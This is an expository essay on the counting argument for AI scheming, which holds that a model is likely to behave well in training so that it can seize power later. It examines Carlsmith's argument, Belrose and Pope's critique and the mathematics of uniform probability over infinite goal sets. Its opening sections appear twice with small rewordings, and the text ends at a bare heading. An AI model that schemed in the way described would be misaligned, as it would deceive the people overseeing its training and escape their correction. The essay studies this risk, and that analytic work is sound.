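# Uniform probability over infinite and continuous sets of AI goals

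## What the counting argument needs from a probability distribution over goals

In AI safety research, a schemer is an AI model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A capable model might come out of training with a goal of its own, work out that behaving well is the way to keep that goal, and act on it once people rely on the model. According to a well-known argument, the counting argument, scheming is likely because more possible goals lead to scheming than do not. Getting from "more" to "likely" requires a way to measure sets of goals. If the set of possible goals is finite, one can count its members, but the set looks infinite. In that case, the obvious method, giving every goal equal probability, either does not exist or depends on how one describes the goals.

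### Carlsmith's argument

The version that most later writers discuss comes from Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters in many small steps so that its behaviour earns a higher score, or reward. He compares only models that already earn high reward. In his running example, the reward is for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

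1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It might want gold coins in the episode. It might want something that almost always goes with them, such as gold round things, if coins were the only gold round things it ever met. Or it might want the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. Paperclips over all time will do, and so will staples or happiness, because each gives the model the same motive to earn reward now and collect power later.
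3. In this sense there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 holds only if scheming works as a strategy. Carlsmith doubts this in places, because training might keep changing the model's goal however well the model behaves, and the model might never get a chance to gain power. If we assume for now that scheming does work, a scheming goal is one that would lead a capable model to scheme, and a benign goal is one that would not. Goal space is the set of all goals a model might have, under some chosen way of representing them. A model that wants only reward in the current episode has a benign goal in this sense, though it may still cheat to get the reward.

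Carlsmith grants that training selects among models, and he counts only those that get high reward. Without this restriction, one could easily reply that almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories produce cars because workers don't assemble the parts at random. But Carlsmith doesn't give a method of counting. In a footnote, he concedes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so it needs a measure (a rule that assigns sizes to sets, as length does to intervals) rather than a literal count.

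Carlsmith puts little trust in the direct step from "there are more possible schemers than non-schemers" to "expect a schemer". He calls the argument that takes this step the strict counting argument and finds two ways to make sense of it. Training might behave as if it drew one model at random, with the same chance for every model that earns high reward. Or training might favour some models over others, but since nobody knows which, we treat each as equally likely to be favoured. Both readings spread probability evenly over individual models, and he sees no clear reason to do that rather than spread it over classes of models.

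Carlsmith illustrates this with a man called Bob who is choosing a restaurant. Suppose the area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. Equal probability for each restaurant gives Chinese food 10/12, or about 83%, while equal probability for each cuisine gives it 1/3. If Bob picks a cuisine first, the number of Chinese restaurants matters much less. Training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class. Carlsmith also points out that selection can quickly overcome a lopsided count. If there are 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every benign one, and each training step can halve the number of goals still in the running, then a hundred steps of selection cancel the ratio. He roughly estimates that a large training run may have more than a million steps.

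Carlsmith gives most weight to the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid schemers. This argument still depends on the number of scheming goals. A model could in principle behave well because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not take that possibility seriously on the same grounds, because it involves only one odd goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" but says that it moves him anyway. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by ordinary methods.

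In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith writes that his other arguments for expecting schemers also depend on the variety of scheming goals. One of them is that schemers can have simpler goals, because so many different goals can lead to scheming.

### The principle of indifference

The strict argument uses the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the counting argument rests on this principle and that the principle is unsound.

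Assigning equal probability to every outcome seems safe for coins and dice. Belrose and Pope argue that dice are no evidence for a general rule of reasoning, because people manufacture them to land evenly. The rule fails even for dice when the outcomes are described more finely. A falling die turns about three axes, and if every resting orientation were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner, which they almost never do. The rule also fails with coarser descriptions. If the only two outcomes are that an event happens or that it doesn't, any event has a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope also give a parallel count over possible neural networks, which falsely predicts that trained networks will fail on new data.

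The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, would keep the principle of indifference but apply it only to the variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, that restriction would still allow indifference over goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the explanation runs the other way, because a model learns many context-dependent habits and a "goal" is a description that people apply to them afterwards. The dispute is partly about what goals are, so someone who thinks that future models will have distinct internal goals need not accept this part of their case.

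They apply the same criticism to the hazy argument, since "lots of ways" presupposes a set of ways and a roughly even weighting of them. I would put it less strongly, because the hazy argument doesn't produce a number and so doesn't need exactly equal weights.

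## What the counting argument needs from a probability distribution over goals

In AI safety research, a schemer is an AI model that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A capable model might come out of training with a goal of its own, realise that behaving well would preserve that goal, and act on it once people rely on the model. According to the well-known counting argument, scheming is likely because more possible goals lead to it than do not. Getting from an amount ("more") to a probability ("likely") requires a way to measure sets of goals. If the set of possible goals is finite, one can count its members. But the set appears to be infinite, and in that case the obvious method, giving every goal equal probability, either is impossible or depends on how one chooses to describe the goals.

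### Carlsmith's argument

The version that most later writers discuss comes from Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters in many small steps so that its behaviour earns a higher score, or reward. He compares only models that already earn high reward. In his running example, the reward is for collecting gold coins within an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. The argument runs:

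1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It might want gold coins in the episode. It might want something that almost always goes with them, such as gold round things, if coins were the only gold round things it ever met. Or it might want the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. Paperclips over all time will do, and so will staples or happiness, because each gives the model the same motive to earn reward now and collect power later.
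3. In this sense there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 holds only if scheming works as a strategy. Carlsmith doubts this in places, because training might keep changing the model's goal however well the model behaves, and a chance to gain power might never come. We can grant the premise for now. A scheming goal is one that would lead a capable model to scheme, and a benign goal is one that would not. A model that wants only reward in the current episode has a benign goal in this sense, though it may still cheat to get the reward. Goal space is the set of all goals a model might have, under some chosen way of representing them.

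Carlsmith counts only high-reward models, so his argument already accounts for selection by training. It therefore avoids the objection that an outcome can be rare among all possible arrangements and still be likely. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, for example, but factories produce cars because workers don't assemble the parts at random. However, Carlsmith doesn't supply a method of counting. In a footnote, he concedes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so it requires a measure (a rule that assigns sizes to sets, as length does to intervals) rather than a literal count.

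### The strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith does not put much trust in the direct step from there being more schemers to expecting a schemer. He calls the version with that step the strict counting argument and finds two ways to make sense of it. Training might behave as if it drew one model at random, with the same chance for every model that earns high reward. Or training might favour some models over others, but since nobody knows which, one treats each as equally likely to be the favourite. Both readings spread the probability evenly over individual models, and he sees no clear reason to do that rather than spread it over classes of models.

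Carlsmith gives the example of a man called Bob choosing a restaurant. Suppose the area has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai. Equal probability for each restaurant gives Chinese food a probability of 10/12, or about 83%, while equal probability for each cuisine gives it 1/3. If Bob picks a cuisine first, the number of Chinese restaurants matters much less, and training might likewise favour or disfavour schemers as a class. Carlsmith also points out that selection can quickly overcome a lopsided count. If there are 2^100 scheming goals for every benign one, and each training step can halve the number of candidate goals, then 100 steps can cancel the ratio. By his rough estimate, a large training run may have more than a million steps.

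Carlsmith gives most weight to the hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid schemers. This version still depends on the number of scheming goals. A model could in principle behave well because it wants the lab's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith would not use the same argument to take that possibility seriously, because it involves only one odd goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal" but says it influences him anyway. His overall probability of scheming, for a somewhat better-than-human model trained by ordinary methods, was about 25%.

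In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith writes that the variety of scheming goals also underlies his other arguments for expecting schemers. For instance, schemers can have simpler goals because so many different goals would lead to scheming.

### The principle of indifference

The strict argument uses the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the counting argument rests on this principle and that the principle is unsound.

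Assigning equal probability to every outcome works for coins and dice, but Belrose and Pope argue that dice land evenly because people manufacture them to, so dice are no evidence for a general rule of reasoning. The rule fails even for dice when the outcomes are described more finely. A falling die turns about three axes, and if every resting orientation were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner, which they almost never do. The rule also fails when the outcomes are described more coarsely, since "either it happens or it doesn't" gives any event a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope also apply the same kind of count to possible neural networks, where it falsely predicts that trained networks will fail on new data.

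The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, would keep the principle of indifference but apply it only to the variables that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, that restriction would still allow indifference over goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the behaviour explains the goal. On their view, a model learns many habits that depend on context, and a "goal" is a description that people apply to those habits afterwards. The dispute is therefore partly about what goals are, and someone who thinks that future models will have distinct internal goals need not accept this part of their case.

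They apply the same criticism to the hazy argument, since "lots of ways" presupposes a set of ways and some roughly even weighting of them. That seems a little hasty, because the hazy argument yields no number and so doesn't need exactly equal weights. But it does need "lots" to mean something that bears on probability. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay illustrates this with a lottery. Most tickets lose, so your ticket will probably lose, but the inference works only because every ticket has the same chance.

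Counting arguments are still in use. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) compare schemers with "fitness-seekers", models that want influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward. They write that counting arguments favour scheming because many different long-term motivations lead to it, so there are, in some sense, "vastly more schemers than fitness-seekers". They refer the reader to Carlsmith for an explanation of that sense. They treat the count as one consideration among several in predicting which kind of model training will produce, and they note that fitness-seekers may have an advantage in speed, since they can skip the reasoning from a distant goal back to present reward. One reader of their post objected that a counting argument is not valid until someone grounds it in the neural network's prior,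 meaning the probabilities that the network's design and training method give to different models before the data come in. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) complains more broadly that many arguments about future AI rely on something like a uniform distribution without stating it, though one commenter there defended the counting at length.

### What a probability distribution is

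Both sides talk about uniform distributions, so it helps to have the rules in view. Mathematicians usually state them in the form that Andrey Kolmogorov gave them in 1933. A probability distribution assigns a number to each event, where an event is a set of outcomes. For a die the outcomes are the six faces, and "an even number" is the event {2, 4, 6}. The axioms are these:

- No event has a negative probability.
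- The event that contains every outcome has probability 1. Some face must come up.
- If events do not overlap, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. With a fair die, "a one or a two" has probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

The rule about sums has two versions. Finite additivity applies it to finitely many events. Countable additivity, which the standard theory adopts, also applies it to an infinite list of events. If you roll a fair die until you get a six, the six appears on roll 1 with probability 1/6, on roll 2 with probability 5/6 × 1/6, on roll 3 with probability 5/6 × 5/6 × 1/6, and so on. These infinitely many probabilities add up to exactly 1, so an infinite list of outcomes can have a probability distribution. In this example, the probabilities shrink as the list goes on.

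The axioms of probability don't require the faces of a die to be equally likely. A loaded die that shows six half the time, and each other face one time in ten, satisfies them all. The equal-probability condition, which requires every single outcome to have the same probability, is an extra assumption. When there are finitely many outcomes, it lets us find probabilities by counting, as the counting argument requires. With n outcomes, each must have probability 1/n, so a set of k outcomes has probability k/n.

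In a space of 1,000 goals, 990 of them scheming, the probability of a schemer is 99% under the equal-probability condition. If each of the ten benign goals is instead a hundred times as probable as each scheming goal, the benign goals have a total weight of 1,000 against 990 for the scheming goals. The probability of a schemer then falls to just under 50%, even though the number of goals of each kind is unchanged.

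### Three pictures of goal space

An infinite set is countable if you can list its members so that each one appears at some finite position. The integers are countably infinite because you can list them as 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. An uncountable set is too big to list this way. The classic example is the set of endless sequences of 0s and 1s, which Georg Cantor proved uncountable. Given any list of these sequences, you can build a new one whose first digit differs from the first digit of sequence 1, whose second digit differs from the second digit of sequence 2, and so on. The new sequence differs from every sequence on the list in at least one digit, so no list is complete. A similar argument shows that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable.

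Writers on AI goals move between three pictures of goal space, often without remarking on it.

Some counting arguments use a finite set of possibilities. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the view that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, on the set of minds that one can specify "in a trillion bits or less". There are 2^(N+1) − 1 strings of at most N bits, which is enormous but finite when N is a trillion. A commenter under *Counting arguments in AI safety* similarly counts over all settings of a huge network's weights at a fixed numerical precision. Because these sets are finite, saying that they contain "more" of one kind of AI than another has its ordinary meaning. Gyges objects that such reasoning also needs a random draw from the set, and that nobody builds AI that way.

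The goals that English can express, including Carlsmith's examples (paperclips over all time, staples over all time), form a countably infinite set. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 strings of one character, 729 of two, and 27^n of n. We can list these strings by length and then alphabetically, and remove those that don't describe a goal. The resulting list contains every goal that English can express, and it is infinite because one can always lengthen a goal with another "and also".

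Goals can vary by degree. David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of arguments for AI catastrophe, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). He uses it to show how mild a misalignment can be. The excess value could be any real number in some range, and each number gives a different goal. More generally, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so with three outcomes a goal is a point in three-dimensional space. There are uncountably many such points. A language has only countably many sentences, so most of these goals cannot be described in it.

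### Why "more" cannot mean a larger infinity

We can compare two finite sets by counting their members. For infinite sets, the standard replacement is cardinality. Two sets have the same cardinality if we can pair off their members with none left over on either side. It seems natural to hope that scheming goals outnumber benign ones in this sense.

Scheming goals do not outnumber benign ones just because they can vary without end, since benign goals can too. A model might want to collect gold coins in the present episode and also to finish next to a blue wall, valuing the wall at one thousandth of a coin, one two-thousandth, one three-thousandth, and so on. These are different goals, because models with them would accept different gambles between walls and coins. Each would reduce the model's reward only slightly, if at all, and none extends beyond the episode, so none gives the model a reason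 to scheme. Each can be paired with a different scheming goal, such as wanting paperclips over all time and valuing a staple at one paperclip, half a paperclip, a third, and so on.

The same holds for the whole classes of benign and scheming goals, not only for these families. In a list of every goal that English can express, the benign goals form an infinite sequence, with a first, a second, a third and so on. The scheming goals do too. Pairing the first benign goal with the first scheming goal, the second with the second, and so on gives every goal of either kind exactly one partner.

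Galileo noticed in *Two New Sciences* (1638) that the perfect squares 1, 4, 9, 16 pair off with all the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, even though most whole numbers are not squares. The even numbers also pair off with the whole numbers if each n goes with 2n. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" do not apply to infinite quantities. Cantor later defined two sets as equal in size if their members can be paired off in this way, and mathematicians have followed him. Many people still feel that there must be fewer even numbers than whole numbers, because the even numbers are only some of them. This intuition rests on a respectable principle, that the whole is greater than the part, but the principle can't be used to compare the two classes of goals because neither class contains the other.

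Ratios don't help either if the benign and scheming goals are both countably infinite. We can assign the first thousand scheming goals to the first benign goal, the next thousand to the second, and so on, so that every benign goal has a thousand scheming goals to itself. We can also do the reverse and assign a thousand benign goals to each scheming goal. Carlsmith's imagined ratio of 2^100 to 1 therefore makes sense in a finite goal space, but not as a comparison of cardinalities in a countably infinite one. A continuum has the same problem, since multiplying by a thousand pairs each number between 0 and 0.001 with exactly one number between 0 and 1.

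Cardinality would distinguish the classes of goals if the benign class were finite. But helpfulness, for example, can be divided as finely as anyone likes into versions that give slightly more or less weight to candour. One commenter under Belrose and Pope's essay in effect treats the benign class as finite by listing helpfulness as its only entry, against a long list of other goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus". Even if the classes did differ in cardinality, that would not determine their probabilities. If a die is rolled until the first six, the probability that the six comes within the first 10 rolls is about 84%, and the infinitely many later rolls share the other 16%.

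### What else "most" could mean

"Most" can be given a definite meaning by counting rearrangements, without using cardinality or probability. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who wanted to show that most reward functions (rules that give a number to each state of the world) favour keeping one's options open. They work with finitely many states and count the ways to rearrange the rewards among them. In a small example, an agent can end in shutdown or in either of two other states that it can reach only by staying on. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six, so "most" arrangements favour staying on. The count is the same for any three different numbers.

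Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. To get a prediction, one has to assume that training could easily have produced any of the rearrangements. For the prediction to follow the count, one also has to assume that training could have produced each about as easily as any other. This second assumption reintroduces indifference, now over rearrangements instead of goals.

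In an infinite goal space, there are other ways to measure how common scheming goals are: their share of the first n goals on a list, as n grows; their share of the volume in a space of parameters; or their total weight when goals with shorter descriptions get more weight. In a comment under Belrose and Pope's essay, another defender of the argument says that one of course needs a measure, and that most goals are misaligned on every reasonable measure. That is a stronger claim than "there are more of them", and we can only check it one measure at a time. The first measure to check is the one the principle of indifference recommends, which gives every goal on the list the same probability.

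## Why an infinite list of goals cannot have equal probabilities

The standard rules of probability don't allow every goal on an infinite list to have the same probability. Suppose we list the goals that English can express as goal 1, goal 2, goal 3 and so on. Philosophers call the problem of giving each the same probability the de Finetti lottery, after the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. The lottery has one ticket for every positive whole number, exactly one ticket wins, and all tickets are supposed to have the same chance. Cosmologists have the same problem when they try to spread probability evenly over infinitely many "pocket universes".

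### The proof

Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, sets out the assumptions behind this result. For a list of goals, they are:

- Every single goal on the list has a probability.
- Probabilities are real numbers, and none is negative.
- All the goals have the same probability (the equal-probability condition).
- The whole list has probability 1, because the model has exactly one of the goals on it.
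- Countable additivity holds, so the probability of the whole list is the infinite sum of the probabilities of the goals. An infinite sum is the number that the running totals approach.

Since the goals are equally probable, each has probability p for some single number p. This number is real and cannot be negative, so it is either positive or zero.

Suppose each goal has the same positive probability p. However small p is, some whole number N is larger than 1/p, so the first N goals have a total probability of N × p, which is more than 1. For example, if p is one in a trillion, the first trillion and one goals have a total probability above 1. This is impossible, because those goals are only part of a list whose total probability is 1. So p cannot be positive.

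Suppose instead that p is zero. By countable additivity, the probability of the whole list is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which equals 0 because every partial sum is 0. But the whole list has probability 1, so p cannot be zero either, which leaves no possible value for p.

The positive case relies on probabilities being real numbers, which guarantees a large enough N. Only the zero case uses countable additivity, since the positive case adds up finitely many probabilities. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) shows that even the zero case needs less than full countable additivity. It is enough to assume that if each statement on an infinite list has probability 1, then so does the statement that they are all true. If p is zero, "the model does not have goal 1" has probability 1, and so does the same statement about every other goal on the list. The model would then, with probability 1, have none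 of the goals.

The proof doesn't depend on the order of the goals, so listing them differently doesn't help. Avoiding the contradiction requires giving up an assumption. De Finetti gave up countable additivity and let every ticket in an infinite lottery have probability zero. Harris (2026), in *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers*, gives up real values and assigns each whole number the probability 1/ω, where ω is an infinite number and 1/ω is positive but smaller than every positive real number. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, suggests that a single ticket might have no probability, even though any two tickets are equally likely to win. One could also drop the requirement that the probabilities total 1 and give every goal a weight of 1, but the scheming goals and the whole list would then both have infinite weight, and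 infinity divided by infinity is not a probability. The remaining option is to keep the standard rules and accept unequal probabilities.

### Nearly all the probability goes to finitely many goals

Under the standard rules, the probabilities can't stay close to equal along the whole list. At most k goals can have a probability of 1/k or more, because the probabilities of k + 1 such goals would add up to at least (k + 1)/k, which exceeds 1. For example, at most ten goals can have a probability of 10% or more. At most a million can have a probability of one in a million or more, so the infinitely many others must all have a probability below one in a million.

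Any probability distribution over an infinite list of goals puts nearly all of its probability on a finite set of them. By countable additivity, the running total down the list approaches 1, so for any small positive number e, such as 1%, it passes 1 − e after finitely many goals. The infinitely many goals after that point share less than e.

The simplest example gives the goals probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Only the first three goals each have a probability of 10% or more. The first ten together have about 99.9% of the total probability, and the first twenty have all but about one part in a million.

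A distribution can be much flatter than this. Suppose goal 1 has a probability of one in a million, and each later goal is 0.0001% less probable than the one before. The probabilities of the first 10,000 goals then differ by at most 1%. Yet the first 4.6 million or so goals account for 99% of the total probability, leaving 1% for the infinitely many goals after them. In a flatter distribution, it takes more goals to reach 99%, but always a finite number.

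De Finetti thought countable additivity should be rejected because it rules out equal probabilities over an infinite list. In a passage quoted by Bartha, he complains that the axiom forces us "to assign practically the entire probability to some finite set of events", perhaps one chosen arbitrarily. He found it strange that a formal rule, which ought to be neutral between distributions, should require such a bias.

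The bias also appears when people try to design a random procedure for choosing a whole number. Norton's *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine* (2016) describes an earlier scheme by Spielman for building the number from coin tosses. One coin supplies the binary digits, and after each digit a toss of a second coin determines whether to stop. The number has n or fewer digits with probability 1 − 1/2^n. About 99.9% of the time, it therefore has at most ten digits and is below 1,024, even though infinitely many whole numbers are larger.

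If the goals that English can express are listed by length, all the goals longer than some length must together have a probability below 1%. The probability axioms don't determine whether that length is 20 characters or a trillion. They also allow most of the probability to go to a finite set made up entirely of scheming goals or entirely of benign ones.

Equal probabilities also fail within a class of goals. Suppose the list contains infinitely many scheming goals, all with the same probability. That probability can't be positive, because enough scheming goals would then have a total above 1. So it is zero, and by countable additivity the whole class has probability zero. Anyone who follows the standard rules of probability and treats all scheming goals alike must therefore conclude that the model will not be a schemer, which is the opposite of what the counting argument is meant to show.

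### Taking the limit of longer and longer finite lists

Uniform distributions on longer and longer finite lists do not approach a probability distribution over an infinite list of goals. For each n, the uniform distribution on the first n goals gives each of them probability 1/n and gives the rest zero. Goal 5 has probability 1/10 when n is 10, and one in a million when n is a million. As n grows, its probability approaches zero, and the same happens to every other goal. In the limit, every goal has probability zero, so the probabilities add up to zero instead of the required 1.

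If the first n goals on the list each have probability 1/n, the total is 1 for every n. But as n grows, the share of the probability beyond any fixed position on the list approaches 100%. When n is a million, for example, the goals after the thousandth have 99.9% of the probability.

Norton illustrates this with a flea that jumps along a tape with N cells, starting at cell 1. At each cell, a random device determines whether it stops or jumps to the next cell. With four cells, the flea stops at cell 1 with probability 1/4. If it reaches cell 2, it stops there with probability 1/3; if it reaches cell 3, with probability 1/2; and if it reaches cell 4, for certain. Its overall probability of stopping at each cell is therefore 1/4. As N grows, the chance of stopping at any particular cell shrinks, and in the limit the flea is certain to leave every cell, so it never stops.

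A random walk spreads out without any cut-off, but it has the same problem. In Norton's version, a walker on an endless row of cells moves up one with probability 1/4, moves down one with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays put. The starting cell is always the most probable position, but its probability falls towards zero. It is about 5.6% after 100 steps and about 0.56% after 10,000. The distribution gets flatter, but the flat distribution it approaches is zero everywhere, and the walker never settles in a cell.

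In a thought experiment by Hansen, which Norton discusses, infinitely many gods pass along an urn that starts with infinitely many balls. Each god removes one ball at random, until a single ball remains. *The supertask of an infinite lottery* (2015) calculates the chance that the last ball is, say, number 7. If ball 7 is still in the urn before the last k removals, it survives them with probability 1/(k + 1). Its chance of being the last ball is therefore at most 1/(k + 1) for every k, so it must be zero.

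The blog post *Uniform Probability on Infinite Spaces Considered Harmful* (2009) shows how the limit can give a wrong answer. A process produces a 1 at step t with probability 1/2^t, and a 0 otherwise. You observe it without knowing how many steps it has taken. Averaging over the first N steps with equal weights gives a probability of about 1/N for seeing a 1, which goes to zero as N grows. But the process is at some step, and the probability of a 1 is positive at every step. Any countably additive distribution over the steps gives a positive answer. For example, if the steps have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the answer is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3.

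The share of scheming goals among the first n can still approach a limit as n grows, but that limit is not a probability distribution over goals.

### Norton's dial

A continuous device seems to offer another way to give infinitely many goals equal probabilities. Norton (2018), in *How NOT to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine*, considers a pointer that spins on a dial and is equally likely to stop anywhere from 0 to 360 degrees. The rational angles, which can be written as a fraction of two whole numbers, form a countably infinite set. So one could match each rational angle with a goal, spin the pointer, and keep the result only if it stops at a rational angle. The dial doesn't favour any of these angles over the others.

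But the pointer stops at a rational angle with probability zero. We can show this by covering the first rational angle on the list with an arc that takes up a thousandth of the circle, and each later one with an arc half as long as the one before. Together the arcs contain every rational angle but take up at most two thousandths of the circle, and we can make that total as small as we like by starting with a smaller arc. Spinning again until the pointer stops at a rational angle doesn't help, because with probability 1 it never will. Nor can we calculate the probability of goal 5 given that the angle is rational, since the usual formula would divide zero by zero.

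Norton also considers a method in which every spin selects a goal. It divides the angles into groups, with two angles in the same group if they differ by a rational amount. A set V is then formed by choosing one angle from each group. Rotating V by each rational angle gives infinitely many sets, one for each goal, and every angle on the dial belongs to exactly one of them. Since each set is a rotation of the others, a fair spin favours none of them.

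But these sets can't have probabilities. If each had the same positive probability, finitely many of them would add up to more than 1, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero instead of 1. The design avoids the contradiction only by giving up the assumption that each outcome has a probability. It is also impractical, because choosing one angle from each group relies on the axiom of choice, an axiom of set theory that guarantees a suitable set V exists but gives no rule for finding its members. Even if we knew the exact angle at which the pointer stopped, we couldn't tell which goal it had selected.

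Another design, by the philosopher Alexander Pruss, gives every goal its own dial, numbered from 0 to 1, and picks the goal whose dial shows the smallest number, so no goal has an advantage. However, if there are infinitely many dials, then with probability 1 every dial has another showing a smaller number, and the design picks no goal.

### Not knowing which goals training favours

Carlsmith's second reading of the strict counting argument relies on ignorance of which goals training favours, not on a random draw. Bartha considers the same idea for the lottery. Suppose two coins look alike, but one lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time. If you pick one at random and flip it, the probability of heads is 1/2, even though neither coin is fair. Similarly, for every mechanism that favours ticket 5 over ticket 8, there is another that favours 8 over 5 and is otherwise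 the same. If you don't know which one is in use, you might consider the two tickets equally likely.

This works for any finite number of tickets. With infinitely many, we must also decide how to weight infinitely many possible mechanisms, and Bartha concludes that the same dispute arises again over those weights. If the weights follow the standard rules, a weighted average of countably additive distributions is itself countably additive, so it also puts nearly all its probability on a finite set. Uncertainty about the bias of training can therefore change which goals are favoured, but it can't make them all equally probable.

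### The probability of scheming can still be anything

The theorem rules out equal probabilities for single goals, but the class of scheming goals can still have a definite probability. Suppose the goals have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the scheming goals are the even-numbered ones, the probability of a schemer is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. If they are the odd-numbered ones, it is 2/3, even though there are infinitely many scheming and non-scheming goals in both cases.

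With unequal weights, we can make the probability of scheming whatever we want. To make it 99%, we can give the first scheming goal half of 0.99, the second a quarter of it, the third an eighth, and so on, and divide the remaining 0.01 among the benign goals in the same way. Every goal then has a positive probability, and the total is 1. Swapping 0.99 and 0.01 makes the probability of scheming 1%. So the theorem is not evidence that scheming is unlikely. But anyone who says it is 99% likely needs a reason for the weights, and equal treatment of all the goals can't be that reason.

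Equal probabilities are still possible if the goals are grouped into a finite number of classes. For example, one could assign a probability of 1/2 to the class of scheming goals and 1/2 to the class of benign goals. The number of goals in each class would then make no difference, so assigning probabilities this way doesn't help the counting argument.

### Equal probability and relabelling invariance

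"Treating all goals alike" can mean giving every single goal the same probability (the equal-probability condition) or, more strongly, requiring that no reshuffling of the goals changes the probability of any set of them (relabelling invariance). The impossibility proof requires only the first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* lists the two as separate principles, FAIR and LABEL.

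For a finite list, giving every goal the same probability is equivalent to requiring that reshuffling the goals never changes a set's probability. If the goals have equal probabilities, a set's probability depends only on how many goals it contains, and reshuffling doesn't change that number. Conversely, if reshuffling never changes a set's probability, then swapping any two goals doesn't either, so they have the same probability.

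With an infinite list, relabelling invariance still implies equal probabilities for single goals, but equal probabilities no longer imply relabelling invariance. If someone gives up countable additivity and keeps only finite additivity, every single goal can have probability zero while the whole list has probability 1. But the probabilities still cannot be invariant under relabelling, as Norton shows in *The Infinite Lottery* with an argument about thirds.

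We can divide the goals into three sets: A contains goals 1, 4, 7 and so on, B contains goals 2, 5, 8 and so on, and C contains goals 3, 6, 9 and so on. We can reshuffle the list to swap any two of these sets, so all three have the same probability. We can also swap the goals in "A or B" with those in C, by exchanging 1 with 3, 2 with 6, 4 with 9, 5 with 12, and so on. So "A or B" has the same probability as C, and therefore the same probability as A alone. By finite additivity, it also has twice the probability of A. Only zero equals twice itself, so A, B and C all have probability zero, and so does the whole list.

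Pruss (2020), in *label independence and lotteries*, shows that the argument needs only a few simple reshufflings and no numerical probabilities. This answers the objection that the argument allows too many reshufflings, including some that nobody could describe. Reshufflings with short formulas can turn any of these sets into any other: the even numbers, the multiples of four, and the even numbers that are not multiples of four. For example, doubling every even number, sending 1, 5, 9, … to 1, 3, 5, …, and sending 3, 7, 11, … to 2, 6, 10, … turns the even numbers into the multiples of four. All three sets must then be equally likely. But the even numbers consist of the other two sets, and Pruss assumes only that combining two separate sets, each more likely than the empty set, gives something more likely than at least one of them. The three sets therefore cannot be equally likely if each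 is more likely than the empty set.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a lottery fair. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton argues that choosing without favour means satisfying relabelling invariance, and he gives up additive probability to keep it. On his view, any two sets have the same chance if both are infinite and both leave out infinitely many outcomes. Scheming goals would then have the same chance as benign ones, however they were distributed on the list. Bartha keeps equal chances for single tickets but rejects relabelling invariance. *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020) argues that full relabelling invariance is probably too strong a requirement, but that equal chances for single tickets are not enough, because a lottery can have them and still heavily favour some larger sets over others.

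The case for rejecting relabelling invariance is fairly good for whole numbers, because they have a natural order that reshuffling destroys. It is weaker for goals, because paperclips, staples and happiness have no natural order. If a probability changes when someone lists them differently, we need a reason to prefer one list to another.

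## Natural density and its dependence on the order of listing

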